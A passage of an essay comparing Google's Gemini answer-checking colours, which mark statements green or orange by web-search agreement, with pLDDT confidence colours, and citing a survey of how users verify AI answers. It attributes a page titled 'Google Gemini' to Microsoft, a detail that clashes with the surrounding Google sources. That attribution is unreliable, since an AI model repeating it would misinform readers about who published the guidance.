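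Google has offered something closer to pLDDT's colours. In 2024, it described a button that checked an answer from its Gemini assistant against web search results. The button highlighted individual statements in green if the search found similar content, and in orange if it found content likely to be different or found nothing relevant. Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, a page of design guidance, presents the colours as a visual expression of uncertainty.

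Like pLDDT, the colours applied to parts of an output, so users could see where to look more closely. But they showed only what a search had found, not how often statements of each colour were right. Google could mark a widely repeated mistake green or a true statement about an obscure subject orange. Google could ground the colours by having experts judge whether a sample of statements was correct and publishing the share of each colour that was.

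Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, the current version of the same help page, describes only links to sources and related content. Links suit how people already check answers. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US users and found that searching online and reviewing the AI's sources were among the most common methods, while asking the AI for a confidence rating was among the least common.
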